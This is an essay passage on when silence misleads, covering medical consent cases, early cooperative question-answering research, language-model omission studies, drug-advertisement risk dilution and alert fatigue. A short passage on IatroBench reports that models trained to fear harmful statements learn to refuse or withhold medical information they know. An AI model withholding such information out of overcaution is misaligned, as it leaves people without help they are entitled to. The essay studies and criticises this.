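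The therapeutic exception is more troublesome. It allows a doctor to withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The Supreme Court warned that doctors must not use it to stop patients from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise, and the exception did not excuse McLellan. In *Rogers*, Justice Gaudron would have confined it to emergencies and to patients who can't take in or properly evaluate the information. If doctors used it more freely, patients would be least likely to hear about the most frightening risks, and an anxious patient could learn very little from a doctor's silence.

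The UK Supreme Court set a larger limit in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. A cardiologist saw him both times and didn't suggest anti-inflammatory drugs, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after his second discharge, and the recorded cause was pericarditis with fluid around the heart. His family argued that the cardiologist should have told him about the drugs as a reasonable alternative.

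The court held that the Bolam test still determines which alternatives are reasonable. Suppose there are five treatments for a condition. One doctor thinks three are reasonable, another thinks all five are, and each has the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. The first doctor must explain those three, with their material risks, but can leave out the other two, so the patient will probably assume that there are only three treatments.

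The family objected that this makes what patients hear depend on which doctor they see. They argued that a judgment about whether a treatment is suitable can include values the patient doesn't share, and that a patient who knew about the option could look for another doctor willing to provide it. The judges replied that requiring doctors to offer information about treatments they considered unreasonable would put them in conflict with their own professional judgment. They also thought that longer lists of options could make patients' decisions worse and encourage defensive medicine.

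The ruling seems fair to the cardiologist, who had medical reasons for thinking the drugs unsuitable. It seems less fair when respectable doctors disagree. A doctor can say "Some of my colleagues would offer you this, but I wouldn't" in a few seconds, without obliging anyone to provide the treatment. McLellan probably couldn't have used the ruling to excuse her silence about caesareans, because she admitted that she would have performed one if Mrs Montgomery had asked. A doctor with firmer views and enough colleagues who agreed might have been able to.

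These cases therefore deal mainly with relevance and willingness, two of the three factors in the mention probability. A doctor who knows of a risk can no longer justify leaving it out on the grounds that other doctors would, and has few excuses for being unwilling to mention it. The third factor, knowledge, remains a matter for the profession. The family's lawyers in *McCulloch* cited a 2018 Court of Appeal decision under which medical expertise settles which risks the doctor knew or should have known about, and the court settles whether they were material. If doctors follow these rules, patients can infer more from silence about the risks of a treatment than from silence about a treatment nobody has mentioned.

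### Too much information and too little time

Critics of this approach say it will overwhelm patients with warnings. In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court answered that doctors don't meet their legal duty by bombarding a patient with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. The aim is a conversation the patient can follow. This is a good answer to doctors who recite every risk to protect themselves, but doctors must still work out how much to say, and saying too much or too little could harm the patient.

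Diplock's worry that warnings put people off good treatment is harder to dismiss. Some patients will refuse an operation they need because a risk frightens them more than it should. But saying nothing sways patients too, towards whatever the doctor prefers. The court's solution was for doctors to explain the risks and then argue for the treatment they think best. In a separate opinion, Lady Hale suspected that McLellan's preference wasn't purely medical, because McLellan seemed to think vaginal birth morally better than a caesarean.

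The judges considered whether the new rule would lead to more lawsuits and more defensive practice. They thought it might do the opposite, because patients who know that a treatment could go wrong and choose it anyway may be less inclined to blame the doctor, but they had no figures to support this. They conceded Bridge's point that results in court would be harder to predict, and accepted this in order to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

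The judges responded to the shortage of time by saying that doctors' professional guidance had long asked for much the same thing, and that a legal duty would make even hurried doctors stop and talk. The guidance in force in 1999 was broadly similar to the later version, which told doctors to mention any serious adverse outcome, even if the risk was very small. Even so, McLellan's practice was to say nothing about shoulder dystocia. That supports the court's view that guidance wasn't enough, but it also gives reason to doubt that changing the law would quickly change what doctors say. The judges pointed out that other countries had lived with similar rules for years, and that healthcare there had "presumably adjusted".

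## How can an answerer work out which omissions will mislead?

An answerer has to decide whether to mention a risk before it does any harm, often in a few seconds, while judges decide afterward whether it should have been mentioned. In the 1980s, computer scientists building question-answering programs tried to write down how a good adviser decides which risks to mention, because a program can't rely on tact or experience.

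Joshi, Webber and Weischedel made the most direct attempt in *Living Up to Expectations* (1984), writing about expert systems, programs that give advice people would otherwise get from a human expert. If an asker expects to be told when something is true, such as that the plaster contains asbestos, the asker may take the expert's silence to mean that it is false. An expert who knows it is true therefore has to say so.

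This rule doesn't cover omissions that are merely unhelpful. If a railway clerk doesn't volunteer a departure time, travellers don't take the silence to mean that the train never departs. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary steps in a familiar activity, such as shelling the eggs in a recipe, which people assume without being told.

Joshi had already proposed a change to Grice's maxim of Quality, which tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false. Under his revised maxim, speakers who plan to say something that may imply a falsehood must also "provide further information to block it". The extra information would seem to break the maxim of Quantity by saying more than the exchange required. But according to Cheikes (1992), in *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals*, Joshi thought changing Quality was more principled than adding an ad hoc exception to Quantity. Under the revised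 maxim, an engineer who knows about the asbestos and lets the owner infer that there is none breaks the same maxim as an engineer who lies about it.

### The student who wants to drop a course

The main example in *Living Up to Expectations* is a student who tells an advising program, "I want to drop CIS577." The student's stated goal is to be out of the course. The intended goal, the reason for dropping it, is probably to avoid failing.

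The two goals can be related in other ways. Someone who asks how to delete old versions of a file may want to get under a storage quota, and moving files elsewhere might do that just as well. Someone who asks for permission to open a file may want to alter it. Sometimes the two goals are the same.

The program must first give a true answer about the stated goal. It then checks whether that answer would mislead a student who is trying not to fail:

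- **Dropping the course is impossible.** The deadline of 15 November may have passed. If the student could still avoid failing by switching to auditing the course, which the university allows until 1 December, the program has to mention that. If nothing would work, it has to say so, because a bare "You can't" leaves the student unsure whether it considered any alternatives.
- **Dropping the course is possible but won't help.** The university may record that the student withdrew while failing, which still counts as a fail.
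- **There is a better way.** The student might be able to take an "incomplete", which gives them more time and saves the work they have already done. If the program only explains how to drop the course, the student may conclude that there is no better option.
- **Dropping the course is the only way.** The program can say so, but doesn't have to.
- **Nothing the student can do will help, but an outside event might.** If the event is unlikely, the program should mention it and say that it is unlikely. If the event would allow the student to do something useful, the program should mention that as well.

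Joshi and colleagues thought it was safe, but not strictly necessary, to mention a likely outside event. This seems backwards, because a student who hears only "You can't drop it" will expect to fail, and that expectation is less accurate when a rescue is likely than when it is unlikely.

They wrote each case as a logical formula. In the formulas, R is the expert, Q is the asker, C is the course and Sc is the student's current situation. RB means "R believes that", and RBQB means "R believes that Q believes that". The expression drop(Q,C)(Sc) stands for the student's situation after dropping the course. For the case where dropping won't help, the formula is:

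RBQB( RB[ want(Q, ¬fail(Q,C)) ∧ ¬holds(¬fail(Q,C), drop(Q,C)(Sc)) ∧ admissible(drop(Q,C)(Sc)) ] ⇒ likely(inform-that(R, Q, ¬holds(¬fail(Q,C), drop(Q,C)(Sc))), Sc) )

In words, the expert believes that the student is thinking something like this: "If the expert believes that I want to avoid failing, that I can drop the course, and that I'll fail even if I do, the expert will probably tell me so." If the expert does believe these things but says nothing, the student will conclude that dropping the course will work.

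The word "likely" stands for a high mention probability without giving a number. In the formula, the student either expects to be told or doesn't, so it can't represent a student who half expects a warning.

Joshi and colleagues proposed turning these nested beliefs into simple checks in advance, so that a program doesn't have to work through them for every question. The checks are whether the action is possible, whether it achieves the goal and whether something else would be better. They also proposed treating every asker as having the most demanding expectations. The program then doesn't need to work out what each student expects to hear, but it will tell some students things they didn't need to know. They left trimming the answer to future work.

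Helpful answers can also mislead. If a driver asks how to get to Marsh Creek on the Expressway, an expert who knows that Route 30 is faster may start giving directions for Route 30. The driver will think these directions are for the Expressway, so the expert has to say first that there is a faster road.

### What the checks catch in the flat

Suppose the engineer runs the same checks. The owner's stated goal is to remove the wall without bringing down the ceiling, and the intended goal is a bigger kitchen.

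The first two checks don't reveal the asbestos problem, because the owner can remove the wall and doing so will make the kitchen bigger, but the third check does. Joshi and colleagues say that an expert must be able to compare methods by their side effects, as well as by how simple they are and how likely they are to succeed. Having specialists remove the asbestos first is a better way to get the same kitchen, so the engineer should say so. Calling it "a better way" understates the danger of breathing asbestos, but it gets the warning into the answer.

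The lease fails the second check. If the landlord can make the owner rebuild the wall, knocking it down won't give the owner a kitchen they can keep, just as dropping the course won't save the student from failing. The landlord's consent is an outside event that would make removing the wall useful, so a full answer might be "If your landlord agrees, you can take it out and keep the kitchen."

Leaving out the loose roof tiles would not mislead the owner under any of the checks. Removing the wall works just as well whether the tiles are loose or sound, and the owner doesn't expect an answer about a wall to cover the roof. The engineer should still mention the tiles because they could kill someone.

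So far this assumes the engineer knows about all three problems. The revised maxim covers only what a speaker believes to be false, and an engineer who doesn't know what is in the plaster doesn't believe that "the plaster is clean" is false. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues use a broader standard, warning against leading the asker to conclude something the expert "does not know to be true". By that standard, the engineer would have to say that nobody has checked the plaster.

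The formulas don't follow the broader standard, though. Under the formula, an expert who doesn't know of any way to avoid failing believes that there isn't one. This is reasonable for a program that contains all of a university's rules, but risky for an engineer, who would be making the owner's mistake of treating "I don't know of a problem" as "there is no problem".

### How far to look

An answer can lead to more false conclusions than an expert can check. Joshi and colleagues addressed this problem in a companion paper from the same year, *Preventing False Inferences*. In one example, someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but unlike most associate professors, he doesn't have tenure (a permanent post). A plain "Yes" would let the asker assume he has tenure, so the expert replies, "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

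The expert probably knows many other unusual things about Sam. The paper proposes that the expert should consider only knowledge that is already in focus, which includes whatever they had to think about to answer the question. Tenure is in focus if it has come up in the conversation. The expert doesn't have to prevent the listener from drawing a false conclusion if they would have to search their memory to discover that it was false.

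This limit keeps the work manageable, but it may exclude the asbestos. An engineer checking whether a wall carries load is thinking about joists and the floor above, and may know that plaster of that age often contains asbestos without having it in mind. Joshi and colleagues say that an expert's focus depends partly on what they know of the asker's overall goals, so an engineer who pictures the owner knocking the wall down may think of the dust. The researchers admit that they need to define focus more precisely.

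Cheikes reviewed this research eight years later and concluded that nobody had made progress on deciding which false conclusions to block. He attributed this to the narrow subjects the programs covered. A program that covers a few courses and a deadline can include everything relevant in its answers without boring anyone, so its designers never have to decide what to leave out.

### Working out what the asker wants

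All of these checks start from the questioner's intended goal, which *Living Up to Expectations* assumes the expert has already worked out. A student might want to drop a course for many reasons, and an expert who guesses the wrong one may check for the wrong problems.

Other researchers were already working on plan inference, which means working out someone's plan from what they say or do. Early programs were built on the assumption that the asker and the expert agreed about which actions lead to which results. Martha Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986), pointed out that this assumption fails when the asker's plan rests on a mistake. She treated a plan as a set of beliefs and intentions in someone's head, so a caller who plans to ask how Kathy is by ringing the hospital has that plan even if Kathy went home yesterday.

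Her main example is a computer user who wants to keep Tom out of their mail file and asks how to change its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. An expert could truthfully give the command. But Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to system managers, so he could still read the file.

The expert should add whatever the user needs to correct their mistake. Depending on what the user already knows, that may be the fact that Tom is the system manager, the rule that permissions don't apply to the system manager, or both.

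In Pollack's account, the expert works out what the user may have got wrong by starting from a rule the expert believes, such as that setting the permissions keeps someone out of the file if that person isn't in the permitted group and isn't the system manager. The expert then removes one condition and asks whether the user's plan would make sense to someone who believed the shorter rule. If it would, the expert has probably found the mistake.

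The engineer could do the same with the wall. The full rule might be that removing the wall will give the owner a bigger kitchen if it carries no load, the dust is safe to breathe and the landlord agrees. The owner asked only about the load. By dropping each of the other conditions in turn, the engineer can see what the owner may be taking for granted. This works only if the engineer already has the whole rule in mind, and Pollack assumed that the expert's beliefs were complete and correct.

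Sometimes no such mistake explains the question. If someone says they want to talk to Kathy and so need to learn how to do a headstand, the expert can't tell what they are thinking. Pollack suggests that a reasonable reply is "Huh?" Her demonstration program, SPIRIT, handled only a few key examples about computer mail. It couldn't judge relevance, so it always gave the fullest answer it could.

People may also ask questions before they have a plan. Sandra Carberry extended plan inference to whole conversations, such as a student asking an adviser about one course after another. Cheikes objected that her system assumed the student intended to take every course they asked about. A student who asked when two courses met might only be choosing between them. Someone who asks an engineer about a wall may likewise be deciding whether to buy the flat, so the lease matters to them before any work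 starts.

Van Beek and Cohen, in *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Cooperative Response Generation* (1991), describe a program that lists the plans that could be behind a question and checks each for faults. If every plan has the same fault, or none has any, the program can respond without working out which plan is the right one. It prompts the user to clarify only if the faults differ.

When a student asks, "Can I drop numerical analysis?", the program considers three possible reasons:

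| Why the student may want to drop the course | What is wrong with the plan |
|---|---|
| To avoid failing | The student will still fail, because the record will show a withdrawal while failing |
| To avoid an uninteresting professor | Switching to another section would be better |
| To resolve a timetable clash | Switching to another section would be better |

The program asks, "Are you trying to avoid failing the course?" If the student says no, it recommends switching sections without finding out whether the problem is the professor or the timetable.

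In another example, a cook making marinara sauce asks whether red wine is a good choice. The cook might be making either of two pasta dishes or a chicken dish, and red wine goes with all three, so the expert can just say yes. But if the expert knows that the dinner guest is a vegetarian, they should ask whether the cook is making a meat dish. Van Beek and Cohen prefer this to an open question such as "What are you making?", because the cook might give an unhelpful answer such as "dinner".

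Cheikes thought this approach involved too much guessing. People usually try to make their purpose clear enough to get a useful answer, and a question like "Do you have change for a dollar?" fits a huge number of plans. He preferred the expert to start with the plan the asker meant them to recognise, then consider its possible undesirable consequences. With the wall, a good engineer probably does something closer to this. Removing the wall means breaking the plaster whatever the reason, so the engineer needn't imagine every reason for wanting it gone.

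### The same problem in language models

The early programs could answer questions only about the few subjects their designers had described by hand. Language models can answer questions about almost anything, so the problem of what to volunteer comes up much more often.

In *Pregnant Questions*, Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) studied what mothers seemed to assume when they asked about pregnancy and infant care. They collected 500 questions, 200 from users of a health app they had built, 200 from Reddit and 100 from a standard set of search questions. Health experts, including obstetricians and nurses, helped identify 2,727 things the askers might believe or that a complete answer should address. One mother asked for a good non-dairy milk to supplement her newborn's feeds, which suggests she thought it was safe for newborns. It isn't, and an answer that only named a brand would not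 have corrected her.

The experts judged between 20% and 31% of the beliefs to be false or subjective, depending on the source of the question. In a sample of 200 beliefs, the false ones were more often hinted at than taken for granted in the question. When experts wrote their own answers, they were more likely to address a belief if it was false, though they also addressed many true ones. Without being told to, they seem to have followed something like Joshi's revised maxim.

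The researchers then gave the list of beliefs to the language model GPT-3.5 and told it to address them. On a five-point scale for completeness, its answers averaged 4.45, compared with 4.43 without the list. But the raters preferred the answers written with the list when a question contained a false belief that the asker very probably held. When the beliefs were true, addressing them may have made the answers less focused on the question. The two raters agreed only weakly about what counted as complete.

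When GPT-3.5 had to come up with the beliefs itself, it missed 63% of those in the sample, including 71% of the ones that askers had only hinted at. That model is now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the comparison suggests that the hard part was working out what the asker believed, and that addressing every possible belief could not replace knowing which ones were false.

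Later research returned to the asker's goals. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) combines language models with a formal model of how people give fuller answers than a literal "yes" or "no". In a small study, 35 people read short scenarios that ended in a question, then suggested three goals the questioner might have.

People most often suggested goals tied to some specific aspect of the situation, which made up 42% of their suggestions. Another 35% were to get the thing the question mentioned, and 17% were to get more general information. When language models suggested specific goals, they were less likely than people to suggest social ones, such as getting something for a friend, and more likely to suggest personal preferences, such as dietary restrictions. A model like this might be good at guessing that the owner wants a bigger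 kitchen, but worse at guessing that the kitchen is for a mother who uses a wheelchair and also needs a wider doorway.

### Missing safety information

*IatroBench* (2026), a set of tests for omissions in medical answers, cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Omissions made up 76.6% of the clinical errors in that study. This doesn't show how often the models left out something important, because it is a share of the errors, not of the answers. The users were also doctors, who may be able to fill in a missing step that a patient wouldn't think of.

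*IatroBench* offers a possible explanation. If training heavily penalises a model for saying something harmful but hardly ever for leaving out something vital, the model learns that refusing is safer. Teaching it more medicine wouldn't fix this, because the model would be unwilling to share what it already knows.

Omissions are also hard to count. *Beyond Omission* (2026) tests answers in English and Bengali against lists of critical information. One question asks what to do when a computer's files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open. A complete answer must tell the user to disconnect the computer from the network and preserve the affected files instead of trying to repair them. The English answer included both instructions. The Bengali answer left out the first and got the second wrong, giving advice that could destroy the evidence. A test that looked only for omissions would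 have missed the second failure.

Tests like these compare an answer with a list written by experts. They can identify missing information, but not what a particular reader would conclude from its absence. Joshi's rule depends on what the asker expects to hear, so the same omission could mislead a frightened home user but not a network administrator.

*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health advice, calls omission a "silent" failure and proposes two remedies. If there are signs of a crisis, the model should give basic safety information even if the user hasn't asked for it. If the user has left out something the answer depends on, the model should ask for it. The first remedy doesn't require the model to know much about the user's goals, because almost anyone in a crisis needs the same few pieces of information. The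 second resembles van Beek and Cohen's procedure.

Some developers also publish principles for how their models should behave. According to *IatroBench*, Anthropic's position in 2026 was that helpfulness takes priority over harmlessness when withholding information would cause harm. This supports warning the owner about the asbestos, but a model can apply the principle only after recognising that an omission would be harmful. The principle also seems to fit refusals better than incomplete answers. A patient who is refused an answer about a dose knows that something is missing and can ask elsewhere, but the owner of the flat doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

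### Is it any easier than helping?

Silence misleads people only about things they expect to be told, and what they expect to be told depends on what they are trying to do. Avoiding misleading silence may therefore require knowing as much about the asker's goals as helping them would, even though a person can avoid lying to a stranger without knowing anything about them.

The course example supports this argument. Every formula that calls for extra information includes the student's wish not to fail. Without that wish, the program would have no reason to mention auditing the course.

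The argument is most convincing when the person asking may have a better option. Taking an "incomplete" is better than dropping the course for a student who wants to save the work they have done, but not for one who never wants to think about the subject again. *A Model For Generating Better Explanations* (van Beek, 1987) claims that a cooperative answer may have to consider a user's overall goals and their preferences among them. An expert would need to know a lot about a student to do this.

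One reply is that an engineer can assume a stranger has the interests nearly everyone shares, such as staying alive and healthy, keeping their money and avoiding being sued. Van Beek and Cohen's procedure shows why that is often enough. Every plan that involves breaking the plaster has the same fault, whether the owner wants a bigger kitchen, more light or a way to reach a leaking pipe, so the engineer can warn about the asbestos without knowing which plan the owner has.

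Mistakes about someone's goals also matter less in warnings than in advice. An engineer who wrongly assumes that the owner wants to do the work personally wastes a sentence on dust masks, but one who designs a new kitchen around a wrong guess wastes much more. An answerer can therefore avoid misleading silence with a rougher idea of what the person wants than advice would require.

An answerer can't always rely on shared interests, though. Maree Whitaker's surgeon could have assumed that any patient would want to keep her sight, and that alone was a reason to mention the risk to her good eye. But patients who agree that pain is bad may disagree about how much of it to accept for a longer life. Similarly, the lease matters a great deal to an owner who plans to live in the flat for 20 years and perhaps much less to one who wants to remove the wall only if it is easy.

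Shared interests also don't reveal what the asker already believes. The builders who know that nearly every wall in the area contains asbestos want to stay healthy as much as the owner does, but they don't take silence about the plaster to mean it is clean. Pollack's computer user had also made their goal clear, and the expert still had to work out whether the user knew Tom's job. The argument may therefore be about the wrong kind of knowledge. When a hazard is serious, it is usually easier to guess what the asker wants than what they know.

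The other reply is that the answerer can ask. "Are you going to knock it down yourself?" takes a few seconds and may reveal more than inference would. But van Beek and Cohen's program generates a question only after it has listed the possible plans and found their faults, and an engineer who works the same way won't ask about a lease if they have never thought about leases. A more open question, such as "What are you planning to do?", would give the owner a chance to mention the landlord, though the owner might mention only the kitchen they want.

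An answerer also has to notice that information is missing, and language models sometimes don't. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut off half of the user's last message before giving it to four models. Claude Opus 4.8 answered confidently instead of pointing out the gap in 6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. These figures come from only 50 messages. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, and the study found that the results depended on the judge. But a model that doesn't notice that half a message is missing may also not notice that the user never mentioned their purpose.

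The argument therefore seems right about better ways of doing things, and about problems, such as the lease, that matter much more to some people than to others. But it seems wrong about the asbestos, which an engineer can recognise as a danger to anyone who breaks the plaster. Even an engineer who can't guess what the owner wants can say "I've only looked at the load", because that requires knowing only what they have checked.

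## Can an answerer avoid false reassurance without listing every risk?

An engineer who worries about leaving something out could try to mention every risk. The answer about the wall would then cover the asbestos, the lease and the loose tiles, but also the noise, the scuffed paint and the chance of dropping a sledgehammer on a foot. It would still be incomplete, because the engineer can mention only what comes to mind. A longer list also looks more complete, so an owner who has heard 20 hazards has more reason to think there are no others.

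Adding minor risks can also weaken the serious warnings.

### Why a longer list can sound safer

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested this with prescription drug advertisements in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*. In the first experiment, 804 Americans listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the rest heard a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. They then rated how serious and harmful the drug's side effects were, from 1 to 7. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as slightly less severe overall.

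The same thing happened with four other drugs, one of them invented:

| Drug and format | Participants | Average severity without the minor side effects | Average severity with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, text of an advertisement | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 |
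| Xylopinol, an invented sleeping drug | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The differences are small, but all five are statistically reliable. They are also in the wrong direction, since a drug that can cause liver damage and a dry mouth is no safer than one that can cause only liver damage.

Sivanathan and Kakkar think people average the side effects when they should add them up. Suppose someone scores each of Xylopinol's four serious side effects, such as memory loss and suicidal thoughts, at 6 out of 7, and headache and dry mouth at 2 each. Adding the two minor effects to the list lowers the average from 6 to about 4.7. The actual ratings fell much less, so if people do average, they must give the minor effects less weight.

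Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial recalled more of the major side effects than people who heard the shorter one (3.18 versus 2.78). But recalling more of them was associated with a higher severity rating only among people who heard the shorter one.

Another possible explanation is that listeners use the list to judge how serious a risk must be to be included. If dry mouth is on the list, being listed isn't very alarming. An owner who hears "asbestos, noise and scuffed paint" might likewise conclude that the engineer mentions everything.

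Either explanation fits the result from a third Xylopinol group, which saw all six side effects with the serious ones in large, bold red type. This group rated the drug at 5.84, almost exactly the same as people who saw only the serious ones. In a separate study, however, changing whether the minor side effects came before or after the serious ones made no reliable difference.

The evidence that dilution makes people want a drug is weaker. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol studies, the longer list had no direct effect on how attractive the drug seemed. Sivanathan and Kakkar found only an indirect link, in which the longer list lowered severity ratings and people who gave lower ratings liked the drug more.

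Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the research institute RTI have tested shorter lists of risks in television drug advertisements. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, showed advertisements to 1,500 adults who had depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Each version gave either the usual statement of major risks or only the risks that were serious and that patients could act on, and some versions added a notice that there were other risks. People who heard the shorter list remembered the risks better. The notice didn't interfere with what they took in, and between 63% and 70% of viewers later recognised it.

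Pink Sheet's *DTC Study Shows Limited Risk Statement Works* (2017) links to a report that viewers who heard fewer risks said they didn't have enough information. They were right, and the owner of the flat would be safer if the engineer's "yes" had also left them feeling that they needed to know more.

The FDA plans to require longer lists of risks in broadcast drug advertisements. These advertisements can currently state the most important risks and send people to a website or phone number for the rest. Radio Ink's *FDA Moves Closer to Rule That Could Push Pharma Ads Off Radio* (2026) reports that the agency wants to end this option and is expected to publish a proposal in December. Without the option, advertisements would have to include every side effect on the drug's approved label. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising* reports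 that the FDA and its parent department have acknowledged that this would make advertisements prohibitively long. The plan may therefore reduce the number of advertisements without making the remaining ones clearer.

### Warnings all day long

Doctors get warnings from their prescribing software all day. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review that had not yet been peer reviewed, found an overall override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

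The usual explanation is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention to alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that included a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They point out that clinicians who had stopped paying attention would override every kind of alert about equally often. In one study they cite, override rates differed a lot between kinds of alert.

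Doctors may also override an alert because it adds nothing to what they know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall. They overrode 60% of those for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, which implies they overrode only about 4% of the rest. Presumably they thought they already knew how patients who had taken the drugs would react. They may have been wrong in some cases, but they weren't ignoring the alerts indiscriminately.

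It is less clear whether all these warnings help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies totalling 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't reliably reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, though the results were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covered 69 studies and more kinds of alert, was more favourable, and almost all of its studies found better prescribing. But it also describes an alert that was nearly impossible to override and delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

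### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue more broadly against relying on warnings. They criticize rules that require one party to give the other a standard set of information before a decision, as lenders, doctors, online shops and the police must do in the United States. They found several hundred such laws in just three states, covering groups as varied as pawnbrokers and dog breeders.

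They agree that these laws address a real problem, since people often have to make unfamiliar decisions while dealing with experienced professionals who have interests of their own. But they argue that the laws regularly fail. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, the business or professional has to present it properly, and the recipient has to read it, understand it and use it well. Failure at any of these points makes the disclosure useless. Mandates can also do harm by taking the place of better regulation.

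Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe an "accumulation problem": people receive so many disclosures that they can attend to only a few. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their later book, highlights their account of a person who tries to read every disclosure for a day, beginning with the small print in a television commercial and the warning label on the toaster. Each disclosure might be worth reading if it were the only one.

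The argument applies only partly to the engineer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to standard packages of information written in advance for everyone, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming information never helps. The engineer can choose a sentence for this owner and this wall. But the owner's attention is still limited, and other people also make demands on it.

### Saying what the answer covers

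The engineer can make silence less misleading without listing more risks. The simplest way is to say what the answer is based on: "Yes, it carries no load. I looked only at the load." The owner then has no reason to expect a warning about the plaster, so the lack of one no longer suggests that the plaster is fine.

Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance of asbestos, and an 80% chance that the engineer was looking out for hazards generally rather than considering only the load. With the mention probabilities used earlier for those two kinds of engineer, 0.729 and 0.162, a bare "yes" lowers the owner's estimate of the chance of asbestos to about 4.1%. If the engineer adds "I looked only at the load", the estimate should fall only to about 8.5%.

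An engineer who says "I haven't checked the plaster for asbestos" alerts an owner who had never thought of asbestos, which "I looked only at the load" can't do. But admitting one gap doesn't reveal the others, so it is safer to combine the two: "I looked only at the load, so I can't tell you about the plaster, for instance."

Asking how the owner will use the answer helps the engineer choose what to say, but it also raises the owner's expectations. Suppose the engineer asks, "Are you knocking the wall down yourself?" and the owner says yes. If the engineer then says only "It carries no load", their silence about other risks is more reassuring than if they had never asked.

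Starting with the gravest risk protects an owner who stops listening after the first sentence. An owner who hears about asbestos first will also probably assume that anything left out of a short list is less serious, which is much safer than assuming the same after hearing about dust. As the red type in the Xylopinol study suggests, it may also help to mark the difference in seriousness: "Asbestos is the one thing here that could really hurt you, and the rest is just mess."

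The engineer can also refer the owner to a specialist, for example by saying "Get an asbestos surveyor to test the plaster." The owner then knows whom to call and what to ask for, and can infer that there is a reason to call. The owner may spend money on a test that finds nothing, so the engineer shouldn't do this for every hazard that is merely possible.

An engineer who knows the asbestos is there still has to say so. "I looked only at the load" would leave the owner thinking the chance of asbestos was about 8.5% when the engineer knew it was 100%. Stating a limit is appropriate when the engineer doesn't know about a risk, but it can be as misleading as a bare "yes" when it replaces a warning.

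### Why a general disclaimer does less

Many answers end with a sentence such as "You should always seek professional advice before starting building work." If an engineer adds it to every answer, the owner can't learn anything about this wall from it, even though it seems to cover the asbestos, the lease and anything else that might go wrong.

An engineer who says "I looked only at the load" tells the owner how much to read into the missing warning about asbestos, because an engineer who had inspected the plaster wouldn't say that. The owner can't learn this from a recommendation to seek professional advice, since an engineer might well give it even after inspecting the plaster. Neither statement is evidence about the plaster itself, because an engineer could make either one whether or not it contained asbestos.

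In the example above, a disclaimer that every engineer uses leaves the owner's estimate at 4.1%. Suppose instead that engineers who considered only the load always use it, and those who looked for hazards use it four times out of five. The disclaimer then raises the estimate only to about 4.3%, whereas stating the specific limit raises it to 8.5%.

The advice is also hard to follow. The owner thinks they have just consulted a professional, and they can't tell from that word whether to ring a surveyor, a lawyer or a roofer.

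A specific limit can lose its value in the same way. If an insurer makes an engineering firm print "We have considered only the structural load" on every letter, even when the engineer also tested the plaster, clients will learn no more from that sentence than from any other small print.

This argument depends on how a careful listener should reason, and real owners may not reason that way. The experiment by Betts and colleagues is related, but it compared advertisements with and without a notice that there were other risks, rather than comparing a specific notice with a general one. Gentry (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosure*, registered an experiment on which disclosures bring people's beliefs about a treatment closer to its actual success rate, but it concerns exaggerated benefits, not unmentioned risks. A direct test would give people the same correct answer about a wall, either alone,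 with a specific limit or with a general disclaimer, and then ask how likely the plaster was to be dangerous. Measuring how many of them paid to have the plaster tested would be even better.

### What is worth the listener's attention

Stating a limit doesn't tell the engineer which risks to name. A rough rule is to mention a risk when:

p × h × u > c

Here p is the chance that the risk is real, h is the harm it would do, u is the chance that the asker doesn't already know about it, and c is the burden on the asker of listening to the warning. The rule treats every warning as preventing the harm, so it overvalues warnings about risks the asker can't do anything about.

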